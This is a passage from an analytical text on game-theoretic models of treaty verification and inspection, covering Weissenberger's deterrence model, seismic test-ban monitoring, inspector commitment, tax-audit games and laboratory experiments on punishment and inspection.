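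In Weissenberger's model, the deterrable type would rather be caught cheating than be falsely accused, because a state caught cheating may keep some of what it gained, while a wrongly accused state has gained nothing. Avenhaus assumed the opposite preference, under which an inspector that always raised the alarm would still deter violations. But a state with the preference Weissenberger assumes will cheat if it expects an accusation whatever it does, so an inspector can fail to deter it by raising too many alarms as well as too few.

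### The detection characteristic

The detection characteristic is the curve of all combinations of detection probability p and false alarm probability α that an inspector can reach with given instruments. The inspector chooses a point on it by setting the alarm threshold. A lower threshold catches more violations but also accuses more partners who complied.

Bradford and Sokkappa (1990), two of Weissenberger's colleagues at Livermore, give formulas for calculating such a curve in *A Computer Model for Analyzing Low-Yield Threshold Test Ban Treaties*. They assume that the logarithm of the estimated yield follows a bell curve centred on the logarithm of the true yield, with a width that depends on an uncertainty factor. With a factor of 2, the usual official figure for seismic monitoring in the 1980s, 95 per cent of estimates for a 150-kiloton test fall between 75 and 300 kilotons.

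The table applies their formulas to a state that tests once, either exactly at the limit or at twice the limit.

| Alarm threshold (kilotons) | False alarm probability for a 150-kiloton test | Detection probability for a 300-kiloton test |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 200 | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| 250 | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| 300 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| 400 | 0.003 | 0.21 |

Better instruments improve both the false alarm and detection probabilities. With an alarm threshold of 200 kilotons, cutting the uncertainty factor from 2 to 1.5 lowers the false alarm probability from 21 to 8 per cent and raises the detection probability from 87 to about 98 per cent. Repeated testing makes false alarms harder to avoid. If a compliant state conducts ten tests at the limit and the errors are independent, the probability that the inspector wrongly accuses it at least once is about 90 per cent at a threshold of 200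 kilotons and 22 per cent at 300.

The way analysts convert seismic signals into yields also affects how often an inspector raises the alarm. Rock under the main Soviet test site carries seismic waves more strongly than rock in Nevada, so analysts who rely on Nevada data must lower their estimates of Soviet yields. According to van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, an Air Force review panel accepted this in 1977 but recommended an adjustment only about half as large as the data suggested, to be fairly sure of not underestimating Soviet tests. This left yield estimates higher than the full adjustment would have, which had the same effect as lowering the alarm threshold. Van der Vink and Paine blame the smaller adjustment for the repeated American charges of "likely" Soviet violations between 1981 and 1990.

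Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, and the article openly criticises opponents of a test ban. But the Office of Technology Assessment's figures support the article's account of the measurements. About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had estimated yields above the limit, and the same methods put a similar number of American tests above it. In a joint experiment in 1988, American instruments placed next to an American explosion measured 155 to 163 kilotons. Soviet seismologists, using the method that Washington had dismissed as unreliable, estimated the same explosion at 140 kilotons.

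### Which rivals can a given instrument deter?

Weissenberger's example uses a simpler curve, p² + (1 − α)² = 1 (written there with x for p and y for 1 − α). At its balanced setting, an inspector catches 71 per cent of violations and wrongly accuses 29 per cent of compliant partners. With the seismic curve in the table, the inspector does better, catching about 84 per cent of violations and wrongly accusing about 16 per cent of compliant partners.

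With false alarms, deterring a rival requires a point on this curve where p is at least (d + fα)/(b + d), where f is the inspectee's loss from a false accusation. Under Weissenberger's ranking, f must now be larger than b, the loss from a detected violation. For illustration, the next table assumes f = 1.5b.

| Gain ratio g | Lowest false alarm probability that deters | Detection probability at that point | Highest false alarm probability that deters |
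|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

The range of workable settings shrinks as the rival's gain ratio rises. At a ratio of 1 only one setting works, and above 1 none does. A state with a gain ratio of 2 has the preferences of a deterrable type, but an inspector with these instruments cannot deter it, so it counts as a violator. Weissenberger also classifies such states as violators.

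Whether a rival counts as undeterrable can therefore change with the technology. With the sharper curve p⁴ + (1 − α)⁴ = 1, whose balanced setting is close to that of the seismic example, an inspector can deter rivals with gain ratios up to about 16. Making false accusations less harmful also helps. If a false accusation harmed the state only a tenth more than a true one, an inspector with the original curve could deter rivals with gain ratios up to 5. Before concluding that a rival cannot be deterred, an inspector should check whether better instruments, or a gentler way of handling doubtful alarms, would make deterrence possible.

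### When the rival might comply anyway

Let δ be the probability that the rival is the deterrable type (Weissenberger's p). Suppose for now that there are no violators, so the rival is a complier with probability 1 − δ. Weissenberger scales the inspector's payoffs so that an undetected violation gives 0 and accepted compliance gives 1. Let u be the payoff from a false accusation on this scale.

An inspector that designs for deterrence chooses the lowest false alarm probability that still deters. Both types then comply. The inspector gets 1 when it accepts their compliance and u when it makes a false accusation, so its expected payoff is

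(1 − α) + uα = 1 − (1 − u)α.

An inspector that accepts everything never makes a false accusation. It gets 1 from a complier and 0 from the deterrable type, which now violates, so its expected payoff is 1 − δ. Deterrence is the better choice when

1 − (1 − u)α > 1 − δ,

which simplifies to

δ > (1 − u)α.

Weissenberger's y is 1 − α, so the right-hand side is (1 − u)(1 − y) in the original notation. With u = 0.7 and y = 0.9, the cutoff is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. A false accusation does 30 per cent as much harm as a missed violation and happens one time in ten, so false accusations do, on average, 3 per cent as much harm as a missed violation. Verification is therefore worthwhile if it has more than a 3 per cent chance of preventing a violation.

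This cutoff is low, since an inspector does better by accepting everything only if it is more than 97 per cent sure of facing a complier. The cutoff is higher if false accusations do more damage, for example by wrecking a useful treaty. It is 0.09 when u = 0.1 instead of 0.7.

The cutoff also rises with the temptation of the deterrable type. For the four gain ratios in the last table, with u back at 0.7, the cutoffs are about 0.01, 0.03, 0.06 and 0.12. As in the earlier examples, the inspector loses more by deterring a more tempted rival, but here the whole loss comes from false accusations, because Weissenberger leaves out the cost of running the system. If that cost is k on the same scale, the cutoff becomes (1 − u)α + k.

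Under this rule, setting the alarm threshold slightly too high sharply reduces the inspector's payoff. Suppose the rival has a gain ratio of 0.5 and the inspector's payoff from a detected violation is 0.3, as in Weissenberger's example. If the threshold is just low enough to deter this rival, the inspector gets 0.97. If it is slightly too high, the rival violates and the inspector gets 0.3 × 0.43, or about 0.13, against this rival.

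Weissenberger concludes that some "excess deterrence" is natural. Raising the false alarm probability from 0.10 to 0.15 lowers the inspector's payoff by only 0.015 and increases the detection probability from 0.43 to 0.53, which is enough to deter a rival with a gain ratio of up to 0.64. Deterrence therefore holds even if the rival's temptation is over a quarter higher than the inspector assumed.

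### Giving up deterrence

An inspector that does not try to deter violations can still try to detect them. In Weissenberger's second design, the inspector takes the probabilities of compliance and violation as given and sets the alarm threshold to balance false alarms against missed violations. Weissenberger calls this the Bayes solution because it relies on the inspector's prior beliefs, which are those it held before seeing any evidence.

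Let w be the inspector's payoff from a detected violation. With no violators and no attempt at deterrence, its expected payoff is

δwp + (1 − δ)[1 − (1 − u)α].

Raising p brings in more detected violations, which are worth w each and come from the deterrable type. It also brings more false accusations, which cost 1 − u each and fall on the complier. At the best setting, a small further increase in p would add as much through the first effect as it took away through the second. On Weissenberger's curve, this happens when

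p/(1 − α) = δw/[(1 − δ)(1 − u)].

Weissenberger's example has u = 0.7 and w = 0.3, so the right-hand side is simply δ/(1 − δ). For δ = 0.1 it is 1/9. Putting p = (1 − α)/9 into the equation of the curve gives 1 − α = 0.994 and p = 0.110. The inspector makes a false accusation six times in a thousand and catches 11 per cent of violations. Its expected payoff is

0.1 × 0.3 × 0.110 + 0.9 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.006) = 0.9017.

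Accepting everything would give the inspector 0.9, so measuring and judging add 0.0017. If a missed violation did a billion dollars of harm, the system would be worth at most 1.7 million dollars.

Whether the Bayes design is best depends on how hard the rival is to deter. If the deterrable type has a gain ratio of 1, deterrence requires a false alarm probability of 0.4 and gives the inspector a payoff of 0.88. The Bayes design is then the best of the three options, slightly better than accepting everything. If the gain ratio is 0.5, deterrence gives 0.97 and is clearly the best option. Including the Bayes design in the comparison barely changes the cutoff at which deterrence becomes worthwhile. For a gain ratio of 1, the cutoff moves from 0.12 to about 0.123.

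Even so, Weissenberger finds that doing without verification is strictly best only if w is 0, meaning that catching a violation does nothing to reduce the damage. This is because an inspector that starts from accepting everything can catch the most blatant violations with almost no risk of a false accusation. On Weissenberger's curve, a detection probability of 10 per cent brings a false alarm probability of only half a per cent. However, this assumes that the instruments are free, and the gains are so small that almost any running cost would overturn the result.

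The Bayes design can perform badly when deterrence is possible. Bradford and Sokkappa's program is similar. The user enters a prior probability of Soviet compliance, and the program searches for the alarm threshold with the highest expected payoff. The prior stays the same whatever the threshold, which amounts to assuming that the Soviet Union would not respond to how closely it was watched.

For a rival that is deterrable with probability 0.2 and has a gain ratio of 0.5, this method gives a detection probability of 0.24 and a payoff to the inspector of 0.81. Raising the detection probability to 0.43 would stop the violations and increase the payoff to 0.97. The method treats the 20 per cent chance of a violation as fixed, but that chance depends partly on the detection probability the inspector chooses.

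In an earlier Livermore report, *Decision framework for evaluating compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, Judd, Strait and colleagues (1988) ask decision makers to consider both the prior probability of a violation and the role of American responses in deterring future ones. Analysts at the laboratory therefore knew about this deterrent role before Bradford and Sokkappa left it out of their payoff calculation.

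### When the rival may violate regardless

Let q be the probability that the rival is a violator. A small value of q strengthens the case for verification, because an inspector that verifies now catches some violations as well as preventing others. The condition for preferring the deterrence design to accepting everything becomes

δ > (1 − q)(1 − u)α − qwp.

With the example's payoffs and a deterrable type whose gain ratio is 0.5, a 10 per cent chance of a violator lowers the cutoff for δ from 0.03 to less than 0.015. Once q reaches just under 20 per cent, the deterrence design is better than accepting everything, even if there is no deterrable type.

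A violator also changes which point on the curve the inspector should choose. Weissenberger compares two settings that both barely deter the deterrable type. The "optimistic" setting has the fewest false alarms, and the "pessimistic" one has the highest detection probability. For a gain ratio of 0.5, the detection and false alarm probabilities are 0.43 and 0.10 in the optimistic setting, and 0.90 and 0.57 in the pessimistic one.

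Suppose that the rival is either this deterrable type or a violator, with no chance of a complier. The inspector's expected payoff anywhere between the two settings is qwp + (1 − q)[1 − (1 − u)α], and the best choice depends on q as follows:

- Up to a violator probability of about one third, the optimistic setting is best.
- Between one third and two thirds, the best detection probability rises steadily, passing 0.71 when the two types are equally likely.
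- From two thirds to about 95 per cent, the pessimistic setting is best.
- Above that, the inspector does best to accuse the rival every time.

In the middle of this range, the inspector already accepts more false accusations than deterrence requires so that it can catch more of the violations it cannot prevent. At the pessimistic setting, it wrongly accuses the deterrable type more than half the time, and few real treaties would last long if that happened.

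Weissenberger points out that always accusing the other side is incompatible with having a treaty, and so reads the last case as advice not to have one. The 95 per cent figure is not a sound guide to when a state should do without a treaty, because it is calculated as if having no treaty were worth the same as signing one and catching every violation. A state without a treaty can also run its own tests, and it avoids the disadvantage of keeping a promise that the other side breaks. *Deterrence and the design of treaty verification systems* (Weissenberger, 1992) addresses this larger question by evaluating a treaty's limits together with the means of verifying them.

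If instruments are useless, the inspector can either accept everything under an unverified treaty or have no treaty. If the rival will violate with probability q, accepting everything gives 1 − q. Having no treaty, again represented by accusing every time, gives 0.3q + 0.7(1 − q). The unverified treaty is better when q is below one half. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2009), the US Senate ratified the Biological Weapons Convention despite its low verifiability. If verification would not have deterred anyone, little was lost by leaving it out, and senators could think the treaty better than nothing without trusting the other parties.

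An inspector can also limit the damage by choosing what to prohibit. Van der Vink and Paine report that the Nixon and Ford administrations accepted seismic monitoring with an uncertainty factor of 2. The administrations reasoned that it would reveal sustained testing above the limit, and that a single undetected test would bring little military advantage. A determined violator could have carried out that one test, but the treaty would still have denied it most of the advantage it wanted.

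### The thaw with the Soviet Union

Weissenberger wrote in January 1991, when many American specialists were losing interest in strict verification. Kenneth Adelman, a former director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued for "arms control without agreement", and therefore without verification. Antonia and Abram Chayes described a move away from strict verification and punishment towards building confidence and settling disputes.

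Weissenberger mentions the high cost of precise verification under new treaties and the political difficulty of punishing violations, but thinks the shift happened mainly because the American view of Soviet power and intentions changed. The model can represent this change as a higher probability that the rival is the complier. As δ falls, the best policy moves from deterrence towards the Bayes design and very little verification. Weissenberger presents this as a way to weigh the uncertainty about whether the "new" Soviet Union would last.

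The order of events fits an older argument. In a 1985 study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Krass thought political shifts elsewhere were far more likely to change attitudes to verification than progress on verification was to change the political climate. Weissenberger allows that verification can also have some influence on politics, because inspections that require cooperation can build confidence.

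The model supports the new view less firmly than Weissenberger's comment suggests. With the example's payoffs and a false alarm probability of 0.1, relaxing is right only if the chance of facing a deterrable rival is below 3 per cent. Better relations could lower an estimate of that chance from 50 per cent to 10 without changing the best policy. Official opinion was also divided. In September 1991, according to The Foreign Service Journal, the United States judged that the Soviet Union had probably violated the treaty on intermediate-range missiles and had negotiated it in bad faith.

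A better argument for relaxing comes from Lewis Dunn, whom Weissenberger also cites. Dunn thought it increasingly implausible that the Soviet Union could exploit violations of the chemical and conventional weapons treaties for significant military gain. His claim concerns the harm from a violation as well as its likelihood. If the harm from a missed violation halves and the harm from a false accusation stays the same, the cutoff doubles from 3 to 6 per cent. An inspector who believes cheating would achieve little can therefore justify less verification, even if the inspector's view of the rival's character has hardly changed.

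The Office of Technology Assessment had made a similar point, writing that people with different views of Soviet motives, and of the role of nuclear weapons in national security, would disagree about the level of verification a treaty needs. Under Weissenberger's rule, such a disagreement affects the decision only if the estimates of δ fall on opposite sides of the cutoff. With a cutoff of 3 per cent, two officials who put δ at 10 and 60 per cent should both choose to deter, while two who put it at 1 and 5 per cent should make different choices from each other.

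### Simplifications in the model

Weissenberger's model has only one deterrable type, with a known gain ratio, whereas an inspector that faces several must also choose which to deter. This omission is serious because of the sharp drop in the payoff. An inspector that believes the gain ratio is 0.5 when it is 0.7 will set the wrong detection target, however well it has estimated δ and q.

The players also use only pure strategies, meaning neither side randomises. The inspector loses little from this restriction. In the 1988 model by Steven Brams and Marc Kilgour that Weissenberger builds on, the inspector can choose to consult its detector only some of the time, but Weissenberger shows that moving the alarm threshold is always better. For example, an inspector that uses a detector with p = 0.8 and α = 0.4 half the time, and otherwise accepts, gets p = 0.4 and α = 0.2. Raising the threshold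 instead would give it p = 0.6 for the same α.

The restriction matters more for the inspectee. A state that can test many times may cheat occasionally, but Weissenberger's rival has to choose once between complying and violating.

The deterrence design also depends on inspector leadership, Weissenberger's assumption that the inspector must follow through on its plan. Weissenberger acknowledges that the result is not a Nash equilibrium, because the inspector would be tempted to relax. The Bayes design doesn't need this assumption, because an inspector that expects some violations has a reason to keep inspecting.

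The model uses the same payoffs for every inspection system, but a stricter system can make a violation less valuable as well as riskier. Under a test ban, for example, a state could muffle a forbidden explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but it would first have to dig the cavity unnoticed. The effort of hiding the test lowers d, the gain from an undetected violation, and therefore the gain ratio. A model with fixed payoffs will then overstate the detection probability needed for deterrence, and may class a state as a violator when the effort of hiding would be enough to deter it.

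Finally, the inspector gets a payoff of 1 from accepted compliance whether or not it has evidence that the other side complied. Chayes (2021) treats both reassurance and deterrence as purposes of verification. Weissenberger lists reassurance among the goals at the start of the paper but gives it no value in the payoffs. If a government needs evidence of compliance to keep its legislature's support for a treaty, verification has value even when the rival is certain to be a complier. The cutoff of 3 per cent would then be too high, and could fall to zero.

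## What changes if the inspector cannot commit to inspecting?

The targets in the last two sections assume that the inspector can commit to inspecting. Without that commitment, an inspector that expects compliance is tempted to skip inspections, since they would cost money and find nothing.

Real regulators do relax in this way. In the early 2000s, to save money, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began to let aircraft manufacturers certify more of their own work. By 2018, according to Wagner and Knoepfle (2021), in *Relational Enforcement*, Boeing was certifying nearly all of its own work. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft then crashed within five months, killing 346 people, and a congressional investigation largely blamed "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The case fits an inspection game only loosely, since a faulty software fix is not a planned violation, but competition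 did push Boeing to hurry, and the FAA had stopped looking closely.

### The equilibrium with a known rival

Suppose the inspector knows the inspectee's gain ratio g but cannot bind itself to a plan. It decides whether to inspect while the inspectee decides whether to violate, and neither sees the other's choice. An inspection costs k and detects a violation, if there is one, with probability h. As before, the inspector loses a from a detected violation and c from an undetected one.

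Without commitment, no pair of definite choices is stable. If the inspector is certain to inspect, the inspectee complies, and the inspector would then rather save the cost of inspecting. If the inspector is certain not to inspect, the inspectee violates, and the inspector would then rather inspect. The only equilibrium is mixed, with each party choosing at random with odds that leave the other indifferent between its options.

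Let s be the probability of an inspection and v the probability of a violation. The detection probability p is then sh, and the inspectee is indifferent when it equals the deterrence threshold:

sh = g/(1 + g), so s = g/[(1 + g)h].

An inspection catches a violation with probability vh and saves the inspector c − a when it does. The inspector is indifferent when the average saving equals the cost:

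vh(c − a) = k, so v = k/[h(c − a)].

*Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) gives the same pair of formulas for a game in which the inspector collects a fine from the violators it catches.

The inspectee's gains affect only the inspection rate, while the inspector's costs mainly affect the violation rate. In the two-type example, an undetected violation costs the inspector 100, a detected one costs 20, and verification costs 30p, or 30 for an inspection that never fails. The violation probability is therefore 30/(100 − 20) = 0.375 whether the inspectee's gain ratio g is 0.25 or 4, but the inspection rate is 0.2 for the first type and 0.8 for the second. A heavier penalty for the inspectee lowers g, so the inspector inspects less often and the violation probability stays at 0.375.

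The violation probability of 37.5 per cent is easier to accept as what the inspector expects, or as the share of many inspectees that violates, than as a probability that a state deliberately chooses. If violations became rarer than this, inspecting would no longer be worthwhile, so the inspector would stop and cheating would become safe again.

The formulas apply only when both probabilities come out below 1. If k is greater than h(c − a), the inspector would not inspect even if it were certain of a violation, and the inspectee always violates. If h is below the deterrence threshold, the inspectee violates even when it expects an inspection every time. Full compliance does not occur in any of these cases.

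### What an announcement is worth

Kilgour and Brams (1992), in *Putting the Other Side “On Notice” Can Induce Compliance in Arms Control*, compare a game of this kind with one in which the inspector moves first. Their simultaneous game has three possible equilibria, and compliance is not certain in any of them. In the sequential game, the inspector announces its inspection strategy and credibly commits to it, which deters the violation with certainty if inspections are likely enough to detect it. In the simple model above, the corresponding condition is that h is at least g/(1 + g), because an inspector cannot do more than inspect every time. Against a rival with a gain ratio of 4, each inspection needs at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting a violation.

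The two-type example shows how much the inspector gains by committing. Without commitment, it is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting, so its expected loss is the same as if it never inspected, 100 × 0.375 = 37.5. With commitment, it pays 24 to deter a rival with a gain ratio of 4, or 6 to deter one with a gain ratio of 0.25.

The inspector inspects each rival at the same rate whether or not it can commit, and von Stengel finds the same in a game played over many periods. If the inspector in that game commits to the random schedule it would have used anyway, the inspectee acts legally for as long as the inspector has inspections left. Without the commitment, the inspectee sometimes violates, because an inspector that is free to stop would have no reason to keep inspecting if the inspectee always complied.

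In the simple model, the inspectee's average payoff is zero in both games, so the inspector's commitment does not harm the inspectee. Kilgour and Brams go further and conclude that both sides generally benefit when the inspector moves first.

The ability to commit is worth most when inspections are expensive. Suppose each inspection costs 90 but saves only 80 when it catches a violation. An inspector without commitment never inspects and loses 100. If it can bind itself to inspect one time in five, it deters a rival with a gain ratio of 0.25 at an average cost of 18. A mere statement of intent would not be enough, because the inspector would prefer to skip each inspection when the time came.

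### Better instruments, fewer inspections

*Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection* (Wittman, 1989) derives several "paradoxes of information", including that better verification technology will be used less often. The formulas for s and v show how this can happen. The next table uses a rival with a gain ratio of 1 and the example's costs, with each inspection costing 30.

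| Chance that an inspection finds a violation (h) | Inspection rate (s) | Detection probability (p) | Violation probability (v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

The inspectee cares only about the overall chance of being caught. When each inspection becomes more reliable, the inspector needs fewer of them to keep that chance at 0.5, so the detection probability stays the same. Violations still fall, because an inspection that rarely fails is worth carrying out even when a violation is fairly unlikely. Judging the inspector by the number of inspections or the detection probability would miss this improvement.

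Cheaper inspections have a different effect. Halving the cost halves the violation probability and does not change the inspection rate at all.

### When the inspector does not know the type

When the rival could be one of several types, those whose gain ratio exceeds the odds of detection violate. If this makes a violation more likely than v, inspecting is worthwhile and the inspector does more of it; if less likely, the inspector cuts back. This adjustment stops when the overall probability of a violation is v, with the types that have the largest gains violating. At that point, p equals the threshold of the marginal type, which is indifferent between violating and complying.

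Given the inspector's beliefs F, the marginal type has the lowest gain ratio x for which F(x) is at least 1 − v, and the detection probability is x/(1 + x). This is the share rule described earlier with a confidence level of 1 − v, except that the inspector's costs determine the level, rather than the inspector choosing it. In the example, the level is 62.5 per cent, well below the 95 per cent that a cautious inspector might want.

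In the two-type example, if the probability m of the high type is below 0.375, that type always violates, the low type violates just often enough to bring the overall probability of a violation to 0.375, and the detection probability p is 0.2. If m is above 0.375, only the high type violates, and p is 0.8. The jump in p therefore occurs at m = 0.375, compared with 0.21 for an inspector that can commit. When m is between 0.21 and 0.375, an inspector that can commit would choose a detection probability of 0.8, while p is only 0.2 for one that cannot.

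At m = 0.5, the detection probability is 0.8 whether or not the inspector can commit, but an inspector who cannot commit loses 37.5 instead of 24. Without commitment, the high type violates three-quarters of the time, because the inspector would have no reason to keep inspecting if violations were any less frequent.

The table below returns to the five beliefs A to E used earlier to separate the average gain from the upper tail.

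| Belief | Probability of g = 0.25, 1, 4 and 19 | Best target with commitment | Inspector's loss with commitment | Detection probability without commitment | Inspector's loss without commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70, 0.26, 0.04, 0 | 0.50 | 17.4 | 0.20 | 37.5 |
| B | 0.20, 0.76, 0.04, 0 | 0.50 | 17.4 | 0.50 | 37.5 |
| C | 0.70, 0.26, 0, 0.04 | 0.50 | 17.4 | 0.20 | 37.5 |
| D | 0.66, 0.26, 0.08, 0 | 0.50 | 19.8 | 0.20 | 37.5 |
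| E | 0.54, 0.26, 0.20, 0 | 0.80 | 24.0 | 0.50 | 37.5 |

Without commitment, the detection probability depends more on the middle of the distribution of types than on its tail. Belief B, which has a larger share of moderately tempted types, leaves a committed inspector's target unchanged but raises the detection probability without commitment from 0.2 to 0.5. Belief D doubles the chance of the type with a gain ratio of 4 but doesn't change the detection probability without commitment.

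These results depend on v being fairly large. If the inspector loses 1,000 instead of 100 from an undetected violation, v falls to 30/980, or about 3 per cent, and the implied confidence level rises to 97 per cent. Under belief A, the detection probability is then 0.8 with or without commitment, and the loss is about 31 without commitment, not far above the 24 with it. When a missed violation would be a disaster, the inspector has a strong reason to inspect even if it is nearly sure of finding nothing, which removes much of the commitment problem.

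Commitment also determines whether learning the rival's type is useful. In the two-type example, a committed inspector could reduce its loss by up to about 14 by finding out how tempted the rival was. An inspector that cannot commit would gain nothing from this, because it loses 37.5 against either type even when it knows which one it faces. It gains only by learning that a rival is not tempted at all.

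### More compliers, same number of violations

Suppose the rival is either a complier or a deterrable type with a gain ratio of 0.25. With the costs in the example, a higher probability that the rival is a complier reduces violations only once that probability is well above one half.

| Probability of a complier | How often the deterrable type violates | Overall violation probability | Detection probability | Loss without commitment | Loss with commitment |
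|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | 0.375 | 0.2 | 37.5 | 6 |
| 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.375 | 0.2 | 37.5 | 6 |
| 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.375 | 0.2 | 37.5 | 6 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 30 | 6 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 10 | 6 |

As compliers become more likely, deterrable rivals can cheat more often before inspection becomes worthwhile, and they do so until the overall probability of cheating returns to 0.375. Once the probability of a complier exceeds 62.5 per cent, inspection would not be worthwhile even if every deterrable rival cheated. The inspector therefore stops inspecting, and every deterrable rival cheats. Further increases in the probability of a complier reduce cheating only beyond this point.

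An inspector that can commit should keep deterring while the chance that its rival can be deterred is above 6 per cent, the point at which deterrence costs as much as the violations it prevents. An inspector that cannot commit stops inspecting when that chance falls to 37.5 per cent. Weissenberger's advice to verify even when the chance is only 3 per cent therefore holds only for an inspector that can commit.

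Violators have the opposite effect. If the chance of a violator is 40 per cent, the inspector always does better by inspecting, so it inspects every time without having promised to. Every deterrable type then complies. The inspector's loss is 30 + 0.4 × 20 = 38, almost the same as when all the rivals were deterrable.

*The Tax Compliance Game* (Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde, 1986) contains a result of this kind for income tax. The US Internal Revenue Service estimated that unpaid income tax in the legal economy grew from $29 billion in 1973 to $87 billion in 1981. Its commissioner, Roscoe Egger, believed that fewer people were paying out of habit and more were weighing the chance of an audit.

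Taxpayers in the model have either a high or a low income. "Habitual compliers" always report their income truthfully, while strategic taxpayers understate it when that pays. The IRS reads the return and then decides whether to audit. Graetz and colleagues do not let the IRS announce an audit plan in advance, because it would want to abandon the plan once the returns were in, and taxpayers would not believe such "empty threats".

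Only reports of low income are worth auditing. The IRS is indifferent between auditing and not auditing them when the share that are false equals the cost of an audit divided by the tax and fine it recovers from a cheat. Suppose an audit costs $1,000, a cheat who is caught pays $10,000, and half of all taxpayers have a high income. The IRS is then indifferent when one low report in ten is false, which means that about 5.6 per cent of all taxpayers cheat. If everyone is strategic, one in nine high-income taxpayers cheats. If only half are strategic, two in nine strategic high-income taxpayers cheat, and the total is still 5.6 per cent. If fewer than one taxpayer in nine is strategic, the IRS stops auditing, and the share of taxpayers who cheat falls with the share who are strategic.

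In this model, a decline in habitual honesty therefore cannot explain falling compliance, as long as enough taxpayers are strategic to begin with. Graetz and colleagues call this conclusion provocative and warn against basing policy on it, partly because it could fail if the audit budget ran out as strategic taxpayers became more common. The warning also applies to arms control, where an inspectorate can rarely increase its visits at will. Reinganum and Wilde develop a companion model, also with a fixed share of voluntary compliers, in *An Equilibrium Model of Tax Compliance with a Bayesian Auditor*.

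In the tax model, a heavier fine reduces cheating because the IRS is assumed to maximise revenue and keeps the fine, which makes each audit more worthwhile. A heavier penalty has no effect on violations in the two-type example, since the inspector gains nothing from it. Arms inspectors do not collect fines either, but if a tougher response to a detected violation also undid more of the damage, cutting the inspector's loss from 20 to 0, the violation probability would fall from 0.375 to 0.3.

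### Making the promise credible

An inspector that meets the same inspectee for years has a reputation to protect. Wagner and Knoepfle show that this reputation can secure the greatest possible compliance without formal commitment. If the inspector misses an inspection, the inspectee concludes that the inspector is no longer vigilant and stops making an effort, and the relationship breaks down. The inspector keeps inspecting to avoid this outcome.

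In this model, the best inspections come at predictable times, because the inspectee has to be able to notice a missed one. If inspections came at random, a long gap could be due to either chance or neglect. Such visits work here because compliance changes slowly, so an inspectee that lets its standards slip cannot be sure of restoring them before the next visit. Predictable visits would do little to deter a violation that a state could finish and clean up between visits. An inspector facing that kind of violation needs surprise, and therefore some other source of credibility.

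Wagner and Knoepfle suggest having one institution plan inspections and another carry them out, or choosing inspections by lot and publishing records that outsiders can check. With either arrangement, the inspector can randomise and still be held to its plan.

Paying for inspections in advance also helps, because the inspector is tempted to skip a visit only by the cost it would save. Suppose that 25 of the 30 in the two-type example goes on permanent staff and equipment, and 5 on the visit itself. The violation probability falls from 0.375 to 5/80, or about 0.06. Against a known rival with a gain ratio of 4, the total loss is then about 26, with 20 for standing capacity and 6 from the remaining game. This is close to the loss of 24 under full commitment, even though the inspector has not committed to how it will use its staff.

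### What happens in experiments

In the mixed equilibrium, heavier punishment should reduce inspections and leave violations unchanged. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, tested this prediction with 196 subjects, some of whom could steal from each other while others could pay to inspect them. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, describe the design in detail. Subjects at the University of Leipzig first earned money in a quiz and then played 30 rounds, with randomly drawn new partners each round. A theft gained the thief 5 points and took 10 from the victim. An inspection cost the inspector 5 points and earned 10 if it uncovered a theft.

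The fine was 6 points in half the rounds and 25 in the rest. A thief who was caught kept the 5 points, so the net loss was 1 or 20, and the gain ratio was 5 or 0.25. The theory predicts inspection rates of 83 per cent under the low fine and 20 per cent under the high one, and a theft rate of 50 per cent under both.

Inspections fell under the high fine, but by much less than predicted, and thefts fell too. *Crime and Punishment* (Rauhut 2006), a set of conference slides on an experiment with the same design and number of subjects, estimates that the high fine reduced theft by about 21 percentage points and inspection by about 15. The predicted reductions were zero for theft and 63 points for inspection. These regression estimates are preliminary, but the published articles report the same pattern.

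Inspectors did not cut inspections enough when the fine rose, so theft had a lower expected payoff than in equilibrium, and potential thieves stole less. Rauhut also finds that people learn slowly in this setting. Rauhut and Junker compared the results with computer simulations and concluded that subjects both misjudged what others were doing and made errors in their own choices. On this evidence, a heavier penalty does deter, at least for a while, because inspectors are less calculating than the theory assumes.

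In the other half of the theory, the inspector's incentives determine the violation rate. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, varied these incentives in an experiment with 200 subjects. Stronger incentives to inspect reduced theft, as predicted, but they also increased inspections, which the theory predicts will not change. In both experiments, people responded to their own payoffs as well as their opponents'.

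*Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) compared fines for breaking a rule with bonuses for keeping it. Standard theory predicts that fines deter violations and that bonuses encourage them. The second prediction makes sense if the authority pays the bonus whenever an inspection finds compliance, because inspections then cost more, so the violation rate must rise to make them worthwhile. In the experiment, fines deterred violations as predicted, but bonuses had a much weaker effect than the theory implies.

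In a separate experiment, Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues let employers choose whether to reward or punish an employee after seeing the results. When employers could do so only after an inspection, rewards and punishments reduced shirking equally well. When they could also act without inspecting, rewards worked better. Rewards can come out of the proceeds of good work, which employers and employees share, but many arms agreements produce no such proceeds.

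None of Rauhut's inspectors could announce a binding plan. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) comes closer to testing announcements, using a field experiment on more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The next year it sent letters to randomly chosen people in both groups, warning some that they would certainly be audited and others that they had a 50% chance of being audited.

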